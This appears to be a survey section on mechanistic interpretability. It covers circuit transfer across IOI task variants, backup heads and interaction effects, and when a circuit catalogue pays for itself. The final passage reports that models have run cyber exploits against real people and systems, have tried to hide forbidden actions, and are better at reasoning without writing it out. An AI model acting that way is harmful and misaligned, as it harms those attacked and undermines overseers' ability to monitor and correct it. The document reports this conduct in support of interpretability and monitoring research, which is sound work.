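A small change in wording can make the recorded circuit misleading even though all its components stay in place. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* showed this in 2024 with two variants of the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The first adds a sentence that repeats the correct name, as in "Matthew and Robert had fun. Matthew was happy. Robert gave a ring to". The second mentions the correct name three times. The table gives the logit differences in GPT-2 small.

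| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse on the variants, as the known mechanism implies it should. But the original circuit, which is supposed to carry out that mechanism, barely gets worse, and on the second variant it scores more than twice as high as the full model.

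Running the stored circuit on the new prompts would have led a forecaster to predict behaviour that the model doesn't show, because the test ablates every route outside the circuit. In the original circuit, only the second "Robert" has a route into the duplicate-token heads. The test therefore removes the competing signal from the repeated "Matthew", and the inhibition heads suppress "Robert" every time. In the full model, inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

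The researchers fixed the circuit by adding connections from the extra mentions of "Matthew". They added 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second to the original 110 connections. The circuit's score dropped, but its faithfulness came closer to 1, at 0.77 and 0.78. A catalogue could have predicted these connections if it had stored a general rule, such as "every repeated name feeds the duplicate-token heads", instead of a list tied to one sentence pattern. That rule would not have shown which repeated name the model would output. Performance is better when the right name comes first in the prompt, apparently because previous-token head 2.2 responds mainly to whichever name came first.

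Two years later, Li and colleagues tested more kinds of change in their experiments with strings of Bs and Cs, while keeping the selected heads fixed. For each of four letter orders, they selected up to 12 heads that help the balance of letters shift the model's preference between two answer words. They scored these heads on removal and recovery, with 1 as a perfect score on each. Removal is the share of the shift that disappears when the heads are ablated. Recovery measures how well the shift reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced with their averages from prompts with the other letter count.

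The selected heads transferred well when the text that asks for the answer was reworded, with removal scores between 0.64 and 0.93 and recovery scores between 0.70 and 0.96. They transferred less well to new answer words. Heads selected for "various" and "successful" had a removal score of 0.77 for "yes" and "no", but only 0.38 for "cat" and "dog". Selecting new heads for "cat" and "dog" raised the removal score to 0.64, and the new sets had an average overlap of 0.24 with the old ones. As mentioned earlier, changing the order of the letters could make transfer fail completely.

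In a wider scan, Li and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words. Only 6% scored at least 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. These thresholds are strict, since the heads selected for one of the four orders scored only 0.66 for removal on their own prompts. The 6% therefore includes only strong reuse, and weaker reuse may be common.

It is more useful for a forecaster to ask whether a change in wording affects the signals that the known heads read or the words they promote, because these results don't support a simple rule that wording matters or doesn't. In the IOI variants, an extra name gave the duplicate-token heads a second signal, whereas rewording the request for an answer in the letter task did not change the evidence.

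### Circuits that differ only on paper

Changing the input can also produce a different circuit without changing the mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should continue "A B C D … A B C" with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each model and obtained 75 circuits.

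The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also gave different edges, so some of the variation comes from the search itself. Comparing only the edges would therefore exaggerate how differently the models copy rare and common words.

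These tests might have been unable to detect a real difference. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one to copy from the prompt and one to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those models.

The findings fit those of *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where circuits for repeated sequences also transferred in all nine pairs. Most of the failed transfers came from the task with boxes. Copying may be more uniform than tracking several items.

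Anyone scoring a forecast should run each circuit on the other condition's prompts, keeping only the edges that the circuit lists, before deciding that the mechanism has changed. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the listed components could raise accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A catalogue that lists components without their connections could therefore seem much more successful than it is.

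### Components that compensate for each other

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either of them can supply the right answer alone. Let a and b be 1 when a head is on and 0 when it is off. The model's score is then

f = a + b − ab

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 1 | 1 |
| A off | 1 | 0 |

Suppose heads A and B can each produce a behaviour alone. The strength of the behaviour is then f = a + b − ab, where a and b are 1 when the corresponding head is on and 0 when it is removed. The behaviour disappears only when both heads are removed, so a researcher who ablates one head at a time would record an effect of zero for each and leave both out of the catalogue. Gradient-based attribution would also miss them, because the slope of f with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero while B is on, and the same holds for b while A is on.

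Neither method accounts for how the effect of one head depends on the other. The slope for A falls by 1 when b rises from 0 to 1, so the mixed second derivative of f is −1. Removing both heads changes a and b by −1 each. Multiplying these two changes by the mixed derivative gives (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is the whole loss.

Tan and colleagues derive the general version for two edges that enter the same component. The interaction is the effect of changing both signals together minus the effects of changing each alone:

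interaction ≈ Δm₁ᵀ Q Δm₂

Here Δm₁ and Δm₂ are the changes in the two signals, and Q is a table of second derivatives that describes how the score's sensitivity to one change in the component's input depends on another. If the result is zero, separate scores for the two edges add up correctly. Otherwise, the effect of each edge depends on the other, which separate scores can't capture. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and ablation often makes large ones. It also applies only where two edges meet, so it doesn't describe a later head that starts to work when an earlier one fails.

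Two groups of heads interacted in Xu's experiments on Pythia. Removing the five movers raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing the five inhibition heads lowered it by 33. If the effects were additive, removing all ten would have lowered accuracy by 26 points. It lowered accuracy by 53, and the model then slightly preferred the wrong name. A catalogue entry that listed the movers as harmless or mildly harmful would have led to a bad prediction here.

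### Measuring a head without its backups

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the way GPT-2 small's backup movers take over to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so comparing what happens with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. To see its effect, we have to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

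Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with a model. While they patch a group of heads with signals from another prompt, they hold some later components at their normal outputs so that those components can't compensate. They don't know in advance which components are backups, so they average over many choices of which ones to hold fixed.

Holding later components fixed reversed the ranking of the name-mover heads in the IOI circuit. In the ordinary measurement, where everything else is free to respond, the main movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. With later components held fixed, the main movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A catalogue based on the ordinary measurement would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Listing known backups in each entry would also help a forecaster predict what happens when someone removes the whole group.

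The same work introduces a search method, JuntaLearner, that patches sets of heads together. It begins with large sets, gradually moves to smaller ones, and learns which heads tend to belong to sets with a large effect. The researchers tested it on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides faithfulness, they used two measures:

- "Kill" is the share of performance lost when the circuit is patched.
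- "Net" is the kill score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

Each figure below is an average over many circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits. The attribution methods rank heads by whether they help or hurt and by how much.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
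| Patching one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The scores in the first row are inflated because the researchers chose those settings by their scores on each task. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored almost the same as patching one head at a time. Ignoring backups therefore made little difference on average across these tasks, although backups can badly distort the scores of a particular group, as they did for the movers. The gap between patching and the two attribution methods is larger, so a catalogue built from gradient estimates may lose more through the approximation than through missed backups.

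Holding later components fixed lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it raised the net score but lowered the other two. Starting with large sets worked better. The researchers estimate that it improved all three scores in every model compared with training on single heads. The two techniques partly overlap, because patching a large set also stops any backup in that set from taking over.

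## How much work does a catalogue save?

Nobody appears to have measured how much work a catalogue saves on a new circuit. Published figures suggest that it would save little computing, because the steps that reuse can shorten, tracing and labelling, already require little. Checking a circuit by intervention requires more, and it remains necessary with every form of reuse. A catalogue could still save researchers a lot of time, but only if its predictions rarely fail.

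### What each form of reuse removes

Using a catalogue involves building it, tracing the new behaviour, labelling what the trace contains, checking the result by intervention, and redoing the analysis when a prediction fails. Tracing every circuit from scratch avoids the first and last steps, so a catalogue reduces the total work only if it saves more on the other three steps than those two add.

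| Form of reuse | Tracing | Labelling | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the circuit of a similar task | Unnecessary if the prediction holds | Roles come with the heads, but may have changed | Still necessary |
| Merging stored circuits | Unnecessary if the union works | Still necessary, since masks contain no roles | Still necessary, and careful merging adds more |
| Trained circuit predictors | Shorter at best, with new measurements for each task | Still necessary | Still necessary |
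| Stored feature labels | Still necessary | Only the grouping remains | Still necessary |

A copied circuit also needs a more thorough check than one traced by path patching. Path patching finds a circuit by intervening on it, so the researcher already knows that many of its connections matter. A copied circuit comes with no such evidence for the new task.

### Measured costs

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, according to earlier Anthropic work that Patel and colleagues cite. Their automated method costs about $0.05 for a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for a dense graph of around 585 features. At the lower price, annotating their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs would cost about $50, while doing it by hand could take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. These figures cover only annotation, and the automated labels can still miss the mechanism, as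 they did on addition.

Tracing a graph is also quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that it takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 mathematics prompts in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per prompt.

The computation needed to find a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks depends on the method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that scoring every component of Pythia-410M by attribution takes 0.8 seconds per prompt. In Khadka's comparison, ACDC's edge-by-edge search needed up to 19,940 runs of GPT-2 small for a single behaviour.

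Checking a circuit takes longer than attribution. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the slowest part of a full evaluation was measuring faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes, which took 12 to 24 minutes regardless of which method had found the circuit.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, report a similar amount of computing for attribution graphs. They edit one fact in Gemma 2 2B, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and compare the graphs from before and after the edit. The features that change are candidates for involvement in the fact. To test these candidates, they patch them in the unedited model and check whether the old answer becomes less likely or the new one more likely. The patching took 10.3 GPU-hours for 24 edits, with a median of 25 minutes per edit, and used more computing than any other step.

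*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Birardi's method of testing features on related prompts. It reports that tracing a graph, running the probes and grouping the features took 14 to 24 minutes on one small GPU. The experiments that swapped one answer for another took from 0.6 hours for painters to 17 hours for state capitals on eight much faster GPUs, or between three and nine GPU-minutes for each pair of answers.

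A routine check could need less computing than these did, because the researchers were also testing their methods. Friedman and Song tried several patching strengths and ranges of layers and ran control sets, while Birardi tested every pair of states. Even so, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the median check in *Circuit-Diff* would cost about 85 cents. At this scale, the computing probably costs less than the time people spend preparing prompts, choosing interventions and interpreting the results. None of these figures include that time.

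### What the catalogue costs to build

*Circuit Insights* reports the compute needed for a detailed analysis of features. Recording where the features are active across 24 million tokens takes about five GPU-hours, and every later analysis can reuse the recording. Finding out what drives 1,000 features takes another eight GPU-hours. Examining their effects on 15 possible next tokens takes about twelve more.

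The dictionary that Friedman and Song used for Gemma 2 2B has 426,000 features. At eight GPU-hours per thousand, analysing what drives all of them would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, or 20 weeks on one GPU.

Simple labels are much cheaper. Patel and colleagues report a price for a dense graph that works out at about a tenth of a cent per feature, so labelling all 426,000 features would cost around $440. But someone would still have to pay for the grouping, so the labels would save less than 60 cents per dense graph, and it would take more than 700 such graphs to recover the cost.

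It makes more sense to label each feature when it first appears in a graph and store the label. This avoids most of the cost of building the catalogue, though it still saves only cents per graph. Storing entries is more useful when they take a lot of work to produce, such as a head's role established by weeks of interventions.

### When does a catalogue pay off?

Let s be the cost of finding a circuit from scratch, c the cost of looking up a prediction and checking it, and m the share of predictions that fail. A failed prediction costs c and then s as well, because the researcher has to start again. The expected saving per circuit is therefore

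saving = s − c − ms

If the catalogue costs B to build, it pays off after B / (s − c − ms) circuits.

Suppose, for illustration, that finding a circuit from scratch takes 20 hours, looking up and checking a prediction takes 4, and building the catalogue takes 200.

| Failure rate | Hours saved per circuit | Circuits needed to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 13 |
| 20% | 12 | 17 |
| 50% | 6 | 34 |
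| 70% | 2 | 100 |
| 80% | 0 | Never |
| 90% | −2 | Never |

The saving disappears when the failure rate m reaches 1 − c/s, which is 80% here. Better discovery tools lower this limit. If they cut from-scratch discovery to 8 hours per circuit while checking still takes 4, the limit falls to 50%. At a failure rate of 20%, the catalogue would then save only 2.4 hours per circuit and would need 84 circuits to break even.

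The best available figure for m comes from the study of task variants described earlier, in which 37% of transfers between variants of the same task failed. At that failure rate and with the illustrative workloads, a catalogue would start to save work overall after 24 circuits. Predictions for less similar tasks would probably fail more often.

Khadka reports enough data to try the formula on a trained circuit predictor. Training the edge-removing policy took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2 small, and each use took about 2,500 more. ACDC averaged 6,626 runs per behaviour on the seven held-out behaviours. If the policy never failed, it would need fewer total runs than ACDC after about 145 behaviours.

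However, on at least three of the seven behaviours, the frozen policy's circuit had a faithfulness below 0.9, while ACDC's reached 0.9. Counting these three as failures puts the break-even point at about 470 behaviours. That estimate is too low, because ACDC also needed the most runs on those three. Using its actual run counts for them reduces the saving to about 260 runs per behaviour and raises the break-even point to more than 2,000 behaviours.

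The formula overstates the saving if predictions tend to fail on the hardest tasks. Khadka claims no saving in total computing, and the comparison with ACDC already favours the policy. EAP-IG, which the policy also uses, takes far less computing than either ACDC or the policy.

The formula can also underestimate the savings, because a failed prediction may still be useful. Someone who used the IOI circuit as a prediction for the Colored Objects task could have concentrated on the missing middle stage, and redoing the analysis would then take less work than s. But the formula holds only if the check catches every failure. A researcher who lowers c by checking less will accept some wrong circuits, and the formula doesn't include the consequences of relying on them.

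### Two hundred circuits and a proposed cache

The largest comparison of circuits made with reuse in mind comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a trained model. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) wanted edited models to use a new fact in longer chains of reasoning. For example, if an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also change its answer when asked who the head of state of that person's country is. For each fact, their method finds a circuit with EAP-IG, keeps the few thousand highest-scoring edges and trains only the parts of the model in that circuit.

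Finding a new circuit for every fact adds to the work of editing, so Zhao and colleagues measured how much the circuits have in common. They took 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, each with 3,000 edges, and calculated the intersection over union of the components in all 19,900 pairs. The overlap was substantially greater than for random sets of the same sizes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could cache representative circuits and use them as starting points, with some refinement for each fact.

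The study did not build the cache or measure any saving. Random sets are a weak baseline, as the earlier comparisons between unrelated tasks showed. All 200 circuits came from one method and one collection of questions, so the shared components may be ones that any such question needs. Storing those in a cache could be useful, but the overlap doesn't show whether an edit made for one fact's circuit would work on another's.

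Zhao and colleagues could test this by editing each fact through a circuit found for a different one. In their existing tests on 1,000 cases, editing through the fact's own circuit gave 67.7% accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 15.1% for editing the same number of random edges and 39.3% for updating the whole model. If borrowed circuits scored close to 67.7%, the cache could replace most of the searching, but there would be little reason to store circuits if they did no better than updating the whole model.

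Even a successful cache might save little work on a model as small as GPT-2 Large. The method searches for the circuit using EAP-IG with only five steps between the altered and original prompts, and the training that follows would still be necessary. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to become a serious obstacle mainly when editing extremely large models in real time.

### Savings that need no prediction

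Shared software can reduce the work even when a new circuit resembles nothing in the catalogue. CircuitKIT, described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), includes methods for discovering circuits as well as a common format for storing results. Most of these methods need pairs of original and altered prompts. Seth and colleagues regard making these pairs as the main practical obstacle that has kept circuit discovery mostly to a few standard tasks.

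With CircuitKIT, the user writes a template for each prompt in the pair, and the library fills both from a table of data. By default, it drops pairs whose prompts have different numbers of tokens, because attribution compares them position by position. It can also grade a dataset green, yellow or red before the user runs circuit discovery. A dataset may get a poor grade if, for example, the model rarely answers correctly or the altered prompts barely change its output.

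After a circuit is found, a single command runs six kinds of test, including comparisons with random circuits of the same size and with circuits found on other samples of the data. For a built-in task, users can go from a model to an evaluated circuit in four lines of code. They still have to interpret the components. Only six of the thirteen discovery methods have been tested across several model families.

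The same software could help someone decide whether a catalogue is worth building. One of its functions finds a circuit for each task in a list and scores that circuit on all the other tasks. If the user chooses a pass mark in advance, they can use the resulting table to estimate m for copied circuits. They would still have to trace a circuit for every task on the list, but those circuits could become the catalogue's first entries.

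### Anthropic's change of priorities

The calculation so far assumes that researchers want a circuit and are only choosing how to get it. In the post *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less emphasis on describing circuits. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

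Part of the reason is that complete accounts have been hard to obtain, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have improved faster. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. Lindsey also argues that the need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led to a particular act.

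A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

For a team with these priorities, s should be the time taken by the fastest method that answers its question, which may be far less than the time needed to find a circuit. An investigator who wants to know whether a model recognised that it was breaking a rule may not need to know which heads carried the information. If a monitor can answer the question in seconds, a catalogue that shortens the circuit analysis by 12 hours doesn't save the investigator any time.

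That comparison depends on the monitor being right, and Lindsey does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Researchers could help check the tools by comparing their descriptions of the model's activity with mechanisms already confirmed by intervention. This would require a few carefully verified entries, and the catalogue would not have to predict new circuits.
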